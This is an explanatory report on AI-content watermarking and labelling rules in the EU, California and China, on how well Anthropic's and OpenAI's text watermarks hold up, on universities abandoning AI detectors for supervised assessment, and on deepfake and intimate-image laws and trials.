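The law firm Barnes & Thornburg distinguishes this duty from that of deployers, the businesses and people who use an AI system. Deployers must visibly label deepfakes and AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. CEPA, a think tank in Washington, notes an exception for content that has had genuine human review or editorial control. A newspaper can therefore publish an AI-written article without telling its readers if an editor has taken responsibility for it, though the text may still contain a hidden watermark.

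The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, but providers of systems already on the EU market had until 2 December to comply. Ball (2026), in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*, attributes this extension to the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, and notes that the extension covered most of the chatbots and image generators people used that summer.

The details are in a Code of Practice. The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced the final version on 10 June. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties in the Act bind companies either way. By Anthropic's count, the Code has about 190 signatories. According to ArentFox Schiff, it requires providers to mark generated text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 words. That leaves out many emails, comments and exam answers, and watermarks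 perform worst on such short texts.

The Code calls for layers of marking, since a file may keep a watermark after losing its metadata. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, says that signatories can support detection by publishing a specification that others can build into their own tools, or by offering users free software or a free online service. Until now, fact-checkers have had to upload a picture by hand to each company's system. With a common interface, a single tool could query all of them. The Code also asks signatories to report the result clearly, including any other information in the mark.

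### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed a statement of origin in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to offer people a tool for detecting it. The act does not cover text, as CEPA points out, so it does not help a university that wants to know who wrote an essay. Text is also the medium where marks are weakest.

China goes further and requires both visible and hidden labels. Its Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, in force since September 2025, apply to text as well as to pictures and sound. Fan describes the hidden label as an entry in the file's metadata that identifies the content as AI-generated, names the provider or gives its code, and includes a reference number.

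They also give duties to the platforms where people post. Article 6 sorts posts into three grades according to the evidence:

| What the platform finds | What it must tell the public |
|---|---|
| Metadata that identifies the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that it is AI-generated | The content is possibly AI-generated |
| Neither of these, but a visible label or other traces of generation | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

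This rule largely allows for an uncertain detector. Only the lowest grade depends on a platform's own judgement of the content, and that grade's label is worded as uncertain. A mistake puts a misleading notice beside somebody's photograph, which does less damage than a fine or a deleted post. The wording of the middle grade is odder, because a user's own admission that content is AI-generated is usually better evidence than "possibly" suggests, though users may be joking or wrong.

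The article does not specify how certain platforms must be. It gives no false positive rate for the "suspected" label, so one platform could apply it to a tenth of all genuine photographs and another to almost none. Readers would then learn little from the label. It may also harm photographers whose real pictures carry it, particularly if the pictures are news. Other legislators could copy the grades and add a tested error rate for each, much as Jabarian and Imas proposed for text detectors.

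### What Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed

Anthropic marks text with a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses in Gemini. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists the models covered, which include Claude Fable 5.2, the whole Claude 5 generation and several earlier models. The mark applies worldwide because Anthropic has no durable way to restrict it by region, and Barnes & Thornburg note that users can't switch it off. Techdirt's *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter* (2026) reports that many users objected, although Google seems to have been marking Gemini's text in a similar way already.

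Anthropic warns that on six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, the mark may not be reliable if a developer changes the settings that control how random the word choices are. A company that builds a writing tool on one of those models could remove the mark this way, deliberately or by accident.

Anthropic acknowledges that a detected mark means Claude probably processed the text at some point, and that the mark can't distinguish an essay Claude wrote from one it heavily edited. A translation by Claude carries a full mark even if a person wrote the original, because Claude chose every word of the translation. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the case of press officers who draft a release themselves and use Claude to tidy it. Stan (2026) makes the same complaint about proofreading in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act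 asks*. Neither of Anthropic's two explanations gives a detection rate or a false positive rate, so an outsider can't tell how long a text must be before a result means much.

OpenAI followed on 5 October 2026 and did publish figures. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports them for a detector set to a 1% false positive rate. On psychology content, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages and about 95% of 400-token passages. OpenAI describes the rates for mathematics as "substantially lower". The company also found that textGrain matched or beat the other methods it tested, including SynthID, but gave no numbers for this. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee's theorem doesn't contradict these results, since it concerns very long texts of which only a small part survives editing.

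Editing does far more damage than brevity. Fan gives the results for 400-token passages after OpenAI replaced some of the words with synonyms:

| Words replaced | Marks found |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| 10% | 66% |
| 25% | 17% |

Replacing a quarter of the words destroys most of the signal because the key's number for each word depends on the words before it, so one replacement also spoils the scores of the words after it. If the program uses the four preceding words, a score survives only when all five words are unchanged. Replacing 10% of the words at random leaves 59% of the scores intact, and replacing 25% leaves 24%. In the 100-word example above, detection would fall from 99% to about 67% with 10% of the words replaced and to 11% with 25% replaced. This is close to what OpenAI found, although textGrain may use a different number of preceding words.

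The companies made different decisions about coverage as well:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Text marked by default | Worldwide, on supported models | ChatGPT and Codex in the EU, for eligible output |
| Developers who use the model through an API | Marked | Unmarked unless the developer switches it on |
| Text detector | Private preview for eligible organisations | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
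| Published detection rates | None | Yes |

According to Rijo, OpenAI said it was cautious because it wanted "room to learn from real-world use and feedback". OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations.

### Who may check for a mark

Anyone can check a file for Claude's signed metadata with a free tool, and OpenAI offers public tools for checking its images and audio. Access to both companies' text detectors is restricted. Anthropic accepts applications from organisations such as regulators, police, media, fact-checkers, researchers and educational institutions, and from some companies that need to check their own output. OpenAI decides case by case who can use its detector, which reports only whether it found a mark, not who the user was or what they typed.

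OpenAI says it keeps the detector off the public web because it could miss marks or produce false positives. In Fan's interview, Li adds that a cheat could use an open detector to check a text repeatedly, changing a few words each time, until the mark disappeared. Wider access would therefore need limits on who may use the detector and how often.

That makes sense as security, but it weakens the case that marks help the public. Ball complains that a provider can comply fully with Article 50(2) while a person who receives a marked image in a group chat learns nothing from the mark. On 2 December, the day the extension for older systems ended, Byrne (2026) reported in *Despite the EU AI Act’s watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise* that large technology companies were struggling to let people check whether their tools had produced a text. Aaronson told Byrne that he was "gratified"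 by the law but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools.

The restriction also matters to anyone accused on the basis of a mark. In principle a watermark is better evidence than a Pangram score, because a second key holder or a court's expert could repeat the test and calculate the chance that the match was a coincidence. But a student whose university has access to the detector may be unable to run it herself, and would have to trust the university's account of the result.

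Even with open access, someone would have to know whose mark to look for. Hof (2026), in *AI watermarking has a decentralisation problem*, imagines a hundred companies that all run the same open model, such as DeepSeek, and each mark its output with their own key. A reader checking a social media post would have to consult a hundred detectors. If each detector has a 1% false positive rate and their errors are independent, a text written without AI has a 63% chance of triggering at least one of them. To keep the overall rate at 1%, each detector's rate would have to be about 0.01%, and it would then miss more marked text. A single tool that queries every provider, as IPTC hopes for, would save the reader time but would still need these stricter thresholds.

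### Text without a mark

A missing mark is weak evidence that a person wrote something. The text may be too short for the mark to be detected, somebody may have paraphrased it, or it may have come from a system that adds no mark. The last gap is hard to close because the program adds the watermark when it picks each word, and the mark is not part of the trained model. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters are public, on their own computer controls that step and can leave the mark out. Researchers have also developed attacks on the marks, and the United Nations University (UNU) describes one that rewrites only the words where the model had the most choice.

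CREATe doesn't think removal tools defeat Article 50. People have long made tools for stripping watermarks and metadata, often to get round copyright, and lawmakers have still kept their rules. Brookings similarly asks only that marking make evasion troublesome enough that most AI content remains identifiable. In practice that means content from popular models, and Brookings expects watermarks to be of limited use where the stakes are high. Li likewise sees textGrain mainly as a safeguard against people who pass on a chatbot's answer unchanged.

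This is a reasonable defence, but how much it covers depends on how many AI-written essays come from systems that mark their text, how many students edit that text, and how often the detector still finds the mark. Suppose that 60% of AI-written essays come from such systems, and that half of the students who use them paste the answer unchanged while the other half replace a quarter of the words. With OpenAI's figures for 400-token passages, the detector would find 92% of the first group and 17% of the second, or about a third of all AI-written essays. If a fifth of all essays are AI-written, finding a mark raises the chance that a given essay is one of them from 20% to 89%, while finding no mark lowers it only to about 15%. The 60% and the half are invented, but a detector that has few false positives and misses many cases is typically much more informative when it finds a mark than when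 it doesn't.

A university could use such a detector to support an accusation, but not to clear anyone. Its rule would also have to fit what a mark can show. A mark is good evidence that a student broke a rule against all use of AI on an assignment, or that she included someone else's marked text. But it isn't evidence of misconduct if the university allows students to translate or heavily edit their own drafts with Claude.

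A duty to mark AI output is much easier to enforce than a ban on AI-written essays, because a regulator can test compliance without judging texts of unknown origin. It can generate a thousand passages with a provider's model and run them through the provider's detector. But if a regulator finds an unmarked article online and wants to hold someone responsible, it must first show that a machine wrote the article, and then whose machine it was. That requires the kind of post-hoc detector that supporters of marking hoped to replace. China's measures also forbid anyone to remove a label maliciously, and to enforce that rule the authorities would have to prove that the label had been there.

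For now, the value of marking also depends on where the user is. The University of Leicester is outside the EU, so an essay that a student there copies from ChatGPT will usually be unmarked. If she uses a current Claude model instead, the essay will carry a mark, but the university can check for it only if Anthropic accepts its application.

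## The case for testing people instead of policing their drafts

Better classifiers and watermarks are ways of finding out who wrote an essay. Many educators think universities should stop trying to find out. They would drop rules against AI in unsupervised work, since nobody can check whether students obey them, and would test what students know under supervision.

Bassett and colleagues, most of whom work at Australian universities, make the fullest argument for testing people instead of policing their drafts. Some of their premises would weaken if detectors became accurate enough, but others would hold for almost any detector.

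### Checking a flag

Bassett and colleagues argue that nobody can confirm a detector's flag, because a person could plausibly have written any text that a model produces.

Universities try to confirm a detector's flags. Some markers search the essay for supposed signs of AI, such as em dashes or the phrase "in conclusion", but models use these because people do. Others try a second detector, which may share the first one's faults. Some have a chatbot answer the same question and compare its answer with the essay, but two answers to one question often look alike. Markers may also compare the essay with the student's earlier work, but students' writing improves. Bassett and colleagues call this confirmation bias, since a marker who starts from a flag will notice whatever supports it.

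These checks can't settle a single case, but a university can learn how often its detector errs without confirming each flag. It could run the detector on essays that its current students typed in an exam room, where staff made sure nobody used AI. If it flagged none of 3,000 such essays, its false positive rate for that kind of writing would probably be below 0.1%. Exam essays are rougher than coursework, so the figure would be only a guide to how the detector treats coursework, but it would partly answer the complaint that vendors test their detectors on papers from before 2019.

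The panel can't be certain that AI wrote a flagged essay, because a person could have written it. But the balance of probabilities doesn't require certainty, so how much it matters that nobody can verify a flag depends on the detector's accuracy.

### What an accused student can say

The university has to prove misconduct, but Bassett and colleagues think students in hearings often end up having to prove their innocence, because they fear that if they say nothing, the panel will believe the detector's flag. Brewton-Parker, an American college, even tells students that they are responsible for proving their work is original.

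A student accused of using AI can't prove she wrote an essay by showing her drafts, because an AI agent can now write a document and revise it over time, leaving a version history like a person's. A lack of drafts doesn't prove that AI wrote it either, particularly if nobody told her to keep any. Bassett and colleagues say a university that wants drafts must ask for them in the assignment, and they worry that students will write more timidly if they know someone may inspect every keystroke.

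A more accurate detector wouldn't solve this problem. If it flagged only one honest student in 10,000, that student would still have just as little to say in her defence, and the panel would have more reason to disbelieve her.

Some students have successfully challenged how universities handled AI-misconduct cases. *Catching the wrong students*, from the British higher-education think tank HEPI, describes a panel that recorded a student's statement as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The Office of the Independent Adjudicator, the student ombudsman for England and Wales, partly upheld the complaint, finding among other things that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers. The ombudsman published summaries of four AI cases in July 2025, and it had upheld three of the complaints at least in part. It says in its casework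 note, *Complaints relating to AI and academic misconduct*, that it still receives few such complaints, and four published cases can't show how often panels make these mistakes.

Bassett and colleagues also distinguish two reasons for asking a student to explain her essay. A marker can ask as part of the assessment and fail her if she refuses, because she hasn't shown that she learned anything. But once the university is investigating her for misconduct, she has a right to silence. They are not entirely consistent, since they call an inability to discuss one's own work "strong evidence" but also say that silence can't count against an accused student. Still, the distinction suggests their remedy, because a marker can grade a student's explanation without deciding whether she used AI.

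### Adding up weak signs

Panels often rely on several pieces of evidence. Bassett and colleagues list detector scores (from one tool or several), typical AI phrases, a change in style, missing drafts, silence and confessions under pressure. They say that no combination of these can show that misconduct is more likely than not.

Two signs that an essay is AI-written can together meet the balance of probabilities. Suppose that 20% of essays are AI-written, and that one sign appears three times as often in AI-written essays as in honest ones. Finding it raises the chance that an essay is AI-written to 43%. Finding a second sign of the same strength, unrelated to the first, raises it to 69%, which is above the 50% that the standard requires.

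In practice the signs are usually related. If a detector flagged an essay because of its stock phrases, and the marker then finds those phrases, she has counted the same sign twice and the chance is still about 43%. The objection holds against the way many panels collect evidence, but it doesn't show that several pieces of evidence together can never be enough. It also matters less as detectors improve, because one flag from a very accurate detector might be enough.

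Britain's exam boards accept combining detector results with other evidence, which Bassett and colleagues reject. Jisc (2025), a British education technology body, quotes guidance from the boards' joint council that detectors, where colleges use them, should be part of a "holistic approach" that considers all available information. Jisc thinks opinion has turned decisively against automated detection, and points out that without it, many assignments depend on human detection alone unless colleges redesign them. A ban on AI therefore still depends on detection after a college switches off the software, because markers have to spot AI use themselves.

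### Missed cases and unclear limits

A detector that never accuses anyone falsely can still fail by missing AI-written work. Bassett and colleagues imagine a class that hands in 50 science reports under a ban on AI. The detector flags 23, all correctly, but misses another 11 that are also entirely AI-written, and the students who submitted those get marks for work they didn't do. The students who escape are likely to be those who know how to disguise AI text or can pay for better tools, so the detector partly measures how well students hide their cheating. This objection would not apply to a detector that missed almost nothing.

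A university could know exactly which sentences came from a machine and still not know where permitted help ended. Bassett and colleagues ask when an assessment begins. If it begins when students receive the question, asking a chatbot for background reading could be misconduct, but if it covers only the final text, students could use AI for early drafts. Bassett and colleagues also criticise the AI Assessment Scale, a popular guide that sorts assignments into five levels from no AI to unrestricted use. One level allows AI for planning but not for drafting, yet a student whose chatbot has produced detailed notes may need to change very little before handing them in.

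Bassett and colleagues conclude that universities can't secure unsupervised assessments and should redesign them. A university could reject their argument about probability and still agree, because a better detector wouldn't help an innocent student rebut a flag or help a panel decide how much AI use was too much.

### Universities that switched their detectors off

Washington State University cancelled its contract for Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept the company's plagiarism software. In *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, the vice provost, Davis (2026), gave instructors three reasons for the cancellation and also cited similar decisions at other American universities.

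1. The detector probably flagged too many honest students. The university had used it on 148,547 assessments in autumn 2024. Turnitin claims a false positive rate of 1–2%, and Davis calculated that even 1% would mean almost 1,485 false flags.
2. False accusations were causing growing distress and anger among students. Between 2023 and 2025, 33% of the hearing board's AI cases ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor had offered no evidence except a detector's result.
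3. Only instructors could see the result, so a student couldn't learn of a problem and raise it with her instructor first.

The figure of 1,485 is an estimate, not a count of accused students, and it assumes that students wrote all 148,547 assessments themselves. If a fifth were AI-written, a 1% rate would give about 1,190 false flags. The choice of detector matters more. At the 0.02% rate that Emi and Spero reported for Pangram, the estimate would fall from 1,485 to about 30, although they didn't measure that rate on student essays.

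The university already refused to accept a detector as the only evidence, so the board had to dismiss cases that rested on one alone, whether or not the students had used AI. The 33% therefore doesn't measure the detector's accuracy either, but it does show that many instructors brought such cases anyway. Those students went through hearings that the university's policy of treating flags as only a starting point should have prevented.

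Davis told instructors to do "the hard work of reengineering assessments". He didn't recommend that staff judge texts by eye instead of using a detector, citing research in which even experts wrongly flagged 4% or more of human texts as AI-written.

Other universities have given similar reasons. *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025), from Canada's University of Waterloo, reports that the tool more than once rated human writing as 100% AI-generated in the university's own tests. Several South African universities explained their decisions to ITWeb, a technology news site. An adviser at Stellenbosch University said that detectors create "an enforcement illusion", and the University of Cape Town said that removing its detector had led to more honest conversations about learning.

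| University | Detector switched off | Main reasons given | Would a more accurate detector answer them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterloo | September 2025 | Unreliable, biased against non-native speakers, expensive | Mostly, except for the cost |
| Cape Town | October 2025 | Unreliable, and a distraction from learning | Partly |
| Stellenbosch | End of 2025 | Unreliable, and gives a false sense of control | Partly |
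| Washington State | February 2026 | False flags, distress, students can't see results | Partly |
| Free State | July 2026 | Inaccurate systems shouldn't replace academic judgement | Mostly |
| New England (Australia) | February 2026 | No remaining rule needs it | No |

Most of these decisions rest partly on judgements about how well detectors work, so better detectors could reverse some of them. The University of the Witwatersrand, which never used a detector, told ITWeb that it would reconsider if sufficiently accurate tools appeared. North-West University still uses a detector as a first indicator, citing accuracy above 98% and a false positive rate below 1%. Waterloo said that no product on the market could effectively identify AI text. The 2026 audits contradict that claim for the best detectors on unedited text, but not for text that a student has disguised.

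### Learning tasks and assurance tasks

The University of New England had a different reason. It had already changed its rules, and since the first trimester of 2026 staff have labelled every assignment as either a *learning task* or an *assurance task*. Students may use AI without restriction in learning tasks, but they do assurance tasks under controlled conditions, for example in a supervised online exam, an oral presentation or a practical. Each unit will generally have at least one assurance task, according to UNE Life's *UNE Assessment Structure* (2026), a fact sheet for students.

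The university turned off Turnitin's AI indicator on 18 February 2026. Using AI in a learning task breaks no rule, so nobody needs to detect it there, and in an assurance task the university relies on the controlled setting instead of a detector. It kept Turnitin's other features because students still have to acknowledge what they copy.

Suppose a history student writes an essay at home as a learning task, and a chatbot drafts half of it. Under a ban on chatbots, her university would have to prove what the chatbot did before it could penalise her. Under the new design, a tutor marks the essay, and she later discusses the same period in a supervised oral exam. If she relied on the chatbot and learned little, she does badly in the oral without anyone having to accuse her of misconduct, but she passes if she used it and learned the material.

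The design removes the middle category, in which students may use some AI but not too much. The AI Assessment Scale and Bassett and colleagues' question about when an assessment begins cause the most trouble there. Some honest students may be worse off, because those who prefer to write without help now compete with classmates who use a chatbot.

Students also should not be able to pass on learning tasks alone. If those tasks carry 60% of the marks and the pass mark is 50%, a student could pass using only a chatbot's work. A university can prevent this by requiring students to pass the assurance task too, or by giving learning tasks little weight.

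### What regulators recommend

The University of New England says it adopted this structure to meet its obligations under Australia's higher-education standards. The national regulator, TEQSA, has published guidance on assessment and AI that calls for security "at meaningful points across a program". On its staff blog, the university summarises three ways of doing this: redesigning assessment across a whole degree, putting a secure task in every unit, or combining the two. The guidance favours the whole-degree approach, which the university regards as a future step.

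The amount of supervision a university needs depends partly on whether it sets a secure task in every unit or plans them across the whole degree. With one in every unit, a 24-unit degree needs at least 24. Planning across the degree could require fewer, perhaps at the end of each year, but lecturers would then have to agree on what those tasks should cover.

England's higher education regulator, the Office for Students, reached a similar view in *Making AI work for students* (November 2026). For the report, it worked with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching, and gathered the views of more than 300 staff and students. The report finds that students can frequently use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without having the knowledge being tested. It also finds that detectors don't identify AI use consistently, and that a university usually can't establish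 conclusively whether a student followed its policy. It concludes that assessments designed to prevent AI use will often be the most effective.

This evidence describes what people in universities experience. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, notes that the participants came from at least 127 institutions and that the research was qualitative, so it can't show what share of assessments a chatbot could pass. She agrees with the conclusions but finds them fairly obvious. She thinks universities know what they should do but lack the money and practical examples to do it.

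The report also doesn't recommend ending coursework. In the blog post *Making AI work for students*, Fleming and Harrison-Graves (2026), a leader from each organisation, praise the University of Bath, where every assessment must either take place in a closed, AI-free setting or assume that students will use AI. They cite a survey in which 94% of students used generative AI in assessed work. Much of that use may be permitted, but a total ban would prohibit something almost every student does.

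Newspapers simplified this advice. In *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, Rust (2026) quotes The Guardian's summary that universities "should return to traditional exams and in-person presentations", and replies that they can protect assessment without scrapping coursework. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), a provost objects to traditional exams more strongly, calling them a poor test of students' skills. Supervised and oral tests also cost money and produce errors of their own.

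Goldbach (2026), whose company sells software for documenting how students write, argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that universities should grade the drafting process instead. He says that students learn by writing an argument, watching it collapse and rebuilding it over several weeks, and that an oral exam can't replace this. He also says that a paraphrasing tool can't fake such a history. That may be true, but the AI agents that Bassett and colleagues describe can produce successive drafts. His point about learning doesn't depend on whether students can fake their drafts, but drafts can prove authorship only if students can't fake them. A university that used drafts as proof would therefore need a detector again, this time for fake drafts.

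### The same idea at a research conference

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has applied similar reasoning to research papers. It allows authors to use AI and asks them to show that they understand the result, whereas NeurIPS used a detector to enforce limits on AI writing in its position papers.

In STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the organisers say that AI has made it much easier to write a paper that solves an important problem without understanding the problem. They expected a flood of submissions, more mediocre papers, and speakers who couldn't answer basic questions about their own work. After long debate, the 99-member programme committee voted for these rules for the 2027 conference:

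- Nobody may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors give their names, so that they have to stand behind their work.
- Submissions are public. This discourages unfinished drafts, and it lets reviewers use language models without breaching confidentiality.
- An author must explain each paper in a video.
- Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose how.

STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author appears on screen. AI may help with the slides and the editing, but a human author has to give the talk. If the authors miss the video deadline, the organisers treat the paper as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

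The committee doesn't need to know who wrote the paper to judge whether someone can explain it. But a recorded talk is weaker evidence than a live one, because nobody can interrupt with a question and the speaker could rehearse a script that a model wrote. Two of the rules still depend on detection. The organisers have no sure way to find undisclosed AI use, and if synthetic video becomes good enough, they may not be able to tell whether the person on screen is real.

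STOC received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years. The organisers thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, and that there might be many more without limits. STOC's public list shows 1,665, about twice as many as before.

| Conference | Increase over the previous year |
|---|---|
| SODA 2027 (theory) | 50% |
| ITCS 2027 (theory) | 66% |
| STOC 2027 (theory) | about 108% |
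| ICLR 2027 (machine learning) | about 200% |

These numbers show that the rules didn't keep submissions near their old level, but the rules may still have had some effect, since nobody knows how many papers STOC would have received without them. The limit of five affects only the few people who would have submitted more, and a 20-minute talk is little extra work for someone who has a paper ready. The count doesn't measure how many of the papers AI wrote or how good they are, and AI may have helped experts produce a greater number of sound results. The list also doesn't show which papers came with the required video.

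The organisers describe the rules as experiments and plan to revise them after seeing what works. They will learn more in June 2027, when people with accepted papers take questions from an audience in Atlanta.

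## Deepfake laws that do and do not need proof that AI was used

Legislators can change what has to be proved in deepfake cases, as universities did when they moved from AI bans to supervised exams. Some deepfake laws apply only to synthetic or altered recordings, so whoever enforces them has to show that a recording isn't genuine. Others forbid publishing an intimate image without consent, whether it is real or fake. A newer kind of law forbids companies to supply software for making deepfakes.

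| What the law targets | Example | What someone has to establish | Does the origin of the recording matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fabricated recording | New Hampshire's deepfake felony, Minnesota's election law | That the recording is altered or synthetic, usually with a harmful purpose | Yes |
| An intimate image published without consent | The US TAKE IT DOWN Act | A lack of consent or a breach of privacy, and harm | Sometimes |
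| A tool for making sexual images of people | The EU's ban on nudification apps | What the tool does | No |

### The first trial under New Hampshire's deepfake law

Since January 2025, using a deepfake to harm somebody has been a felony in New Hampshire. According to The Laconia Daily Sun, a spokesperson for the state's courts confirmed that the first person charged under the law was Jaxen Cole, who performs motorcycle stunts on social media.

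The indictment accused Cole of posting a police officer's body-camera footage in February 2025 with the officer's words changed. As The Laconia Daily Sun describes the video, the officer asks Cole why he took off up a hill, and then tells him that he is "obviously the best at what you do". The text of the statute, the New Hampshire General Court's *Fraudulent Use of Deepfakes*, required the jury to find three things before it could convict:

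1. Cole knowingly created, distributed or presented the recording.
2. The recording was a deepfake of an identifiable person. Here that meant someone had digitally altered the officer's voice so that he appeared to say something he never said.
3. Cole's purpose was to embarrass, harass or defame the officer, or to harm him in one of the other ways the statute lists.

The statute exempts satire and parody. Before the trial, Cole's lawyer said that the video was clearly protected and was clearly not what the legislature had in mind. In September 2026 the jury found Cole not guilty on both counts, as Martin reported in *Jury finds internet personality not guilty on felony deepfake charges*.

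*New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap* (Sandle, 2026) connects the verdict to the difficulty of proving that AI made something. Jurors don't have to explain their verdicts, so we can't tell from the acquittal alone which point they found unproven, but it is unlikely to have been the use of AI. Prosecutors could compare the posted version with the original footage, which the police had. They also didn't have to prove that Cole used AI, because the statute requires only that someone "digitally altered" a face, body or voice, and an ordinary audio editor can do that. The jury probably had more trouble with Cole's purpose, or with whether the video was a joke.

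AI does matter for one exemption, which covers recordings that depend substantially on a human impersonator and not on AI. It would probably protect a comedian who imitated the officer and dubbed his own voice over the footage, but not someone who did the same with a voice-cloning program. If a defendant claimed that a friend had done the voice, prosecutors would need to know whether AI had produced it. They could use the original footage to show that the words were false, but not to tell whether a person or AI had produced the voice.

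### Election laws and free speech

New Hampshire had already held one trial over a deepfake, under older laws. Steven Kramer, a political consultant, arranged calls to thousands of voters in an AI imitation of President Biden's voice two days before the state's presidential primary in January 2024. Ramer's *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* reports that Kramer admitted this, but a jury acquitted him in June 2025 of 11 charges of voter suppression and 11 of impersonating a candidate.

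According to a WBUR report that a blogger reposted in *How to use deepfake* (2025), Kramer argued that the voter suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a straw poll that the national party hadn't approved. His lawyers added that he hadn't impersonated a candidate, since the message didn't include Biden's name and Biden hadn't declared himself a candidate in that primary. Neither argument depended on whether the audio was AI-generated, so even a perfect audio detector would not have strengthened the prosecution's case.

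California's election law, AB 2839, which restricted deceptive digital content about candidates in the months around an election, failed for a different reason. A federal court struck it down entirely in August 2025 on free-speech grounds and permanently barred the state from enforcing it, according to Recording Law, a legal information site. One of the challengers, Christopher Kohls, had published a mock campaign advertisement with an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice and had labelled it a parody, so nobody disputed how he made it. The same judge threw out a companion law that would have made large platforms block or label election deepfakes, relying on Section 230, the federal statute that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

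In the first challenge to Minnesota's law, Kohls and a state legislator, Mary Franson, asked a federal judge to suspend it while their case went ahead. The judge refused in January 2025, without ruling that the law was constitutional. She found that Kohls had no standing because the law probably didn't cover his labelled parodies, and that Franson had waited too long to sue. X Corp., which runs the social network X, sued separately in April 2025, relying on free speech and Section 230.

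Courts have also stopped officials before any prosecution. A federal judge blocked Vermont's attorney general from investigating the maker of a satirical AI video about a Democratic candidate, according to *Democrat AG Targeted a Content Creator for Bashing Leftist Candidate* (Charles, 2026), an article on the conservative site Townhall.

Recording Law considers New Hampshire's separate law on election advertising more likely to survive such free speech challenges, because it requires synthetic media to be labelled rather than banning it. But an official who wants to penalise a campaign for an unlabelled advertisement still has to prove that the advertisement is synthetic.

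In the New Hampshire trials and the California case, people either admitted the origin of the recording or had a good way to check it. These cases are a skewed sample, because prosecutors prefer cases they can prove, and people who openly make parodies are more likely than anonymous forgers to sue for the right to publish their work. If an unknown account posted a fake recording of a private conversation, investigators might find neither an original nor a suspect, and the case would never reach a jury. The absence of acquittals for lack of proof is therefore weak evidence of how often proof is lacking.

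Once investigators find the maker, they may not need to analyse the file. In a trial that began in June 2026, a federal jury in Springfield convicted a man who had used AI to produce obscene images. The U.S. Department of Justice says data on his computer showed him using an AI image-generation website. Such evidence records what the person did, so it doesn't get weaker as the images become more realistic.

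Prosecutors can also choose an offence that doesn't mention AI. AP News' *Former school athletic director gets 4 months in jail* (2025) reports on a Maryland man whom prosecutors accused of using AI to fake a racist and antisemitic recording of his school's principal. He accepted a plea deal for disrupting school operations. This option works only if the fake causes trouble that an older law covers, and many political fakes won't.

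### Intimate images and consent

Two months after Cole's acquittal, another New Hampshire jury convicted a state legislator under a law against sharing private sexual images without consent. Each count carries a maximum sentence of three and a half to seven years, according to New Hampshire Public Radio's *NH Rep. Bryan Morse convicted of sharing private sexual images without consent* (2026). The person in an image can usually testify about consent, but may not know how the image was made. The two trials had little in common, though, so the different verdicts don't show that one law works better.

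A consent law can still depend on how an image was made if its wording covers only real recordings. Canada's offence applies to an intimate recording "made by any means", and an Ontario case, R. v. Kapoor, appears to have left fake nudes outside it. If so, a defendant could avoid conviction by showing that the picture was synthetic. The White Hatter, a Canadian blog on internet safety, argues that a judge could read the phrase more broadly, since the difference between real and fake images is "technical, not moral". It relies on a 1991 Supreme Court of Canada decision that lets judges adapt the common law in small steps. That decision concerned judge-made rules, so it is a weaker reason to extend a criminal offence that Parliament wrote.

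The US TAKE IT DOWN Act, which became law in May 2025, avoids the gap by naming both kinds of image. It makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person online, and sets out one offence for authentic images and another for what it calls digital forgeries. For images of adults, they compare as follows:

| | Authentic image | Digital forgery |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy or consent | The publisher knew, or should have known, that the person expected privacy when someone made or obtained the image | The person did not consent to publication |
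| Earlier exposure | The person had not voluntarily exposed what it shows in a public or commercial setting | The same |
| Public interest | What it shows is not a matter of public concern | The same |
| Harm | The publisher intended harm, or publication caused it | The same |
| Longest prison term for publishing | 2 years | 2 years |
| Longest prison term for threatening to publish | 2 years | 18 months |

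Origin affects only the first and last rows. Suppose a man posts a nude picture of his former girlfriend. If she sent it to him, prosecutors must show that she could expect him to keep it private. If he made it with an app from a holiday photograph, they must show that she didn't agree to its publication. She will normally know whether she posed for such a picture, and prosecutors who remain unsure can charge both offences in the alternative. Cases are harder when the victim can't know, for example because someone might have filmed her secretly.

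Under the definition of a digital forgery, a reasonable person who views the image as a whole must be unable to distinguish it from an authentic one. Prosecutors will therefore find the definition easier to satisfy as image generators improve. A crude fake that anyone could spot falls outside the offence, although it may humiliate the person depicted almost as much.

The Act also gives victims a quicker remedy than a trial. Since 19 May 2026, websites and apps that mainly host users' posts have had to offer a way to request removal. The person shown, or someone acting for them, must sign a request, identify where the image is, and state a good-faith belief that it was published without the person's consent. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and must make reasonable efforts to find and remove identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces these requirements.

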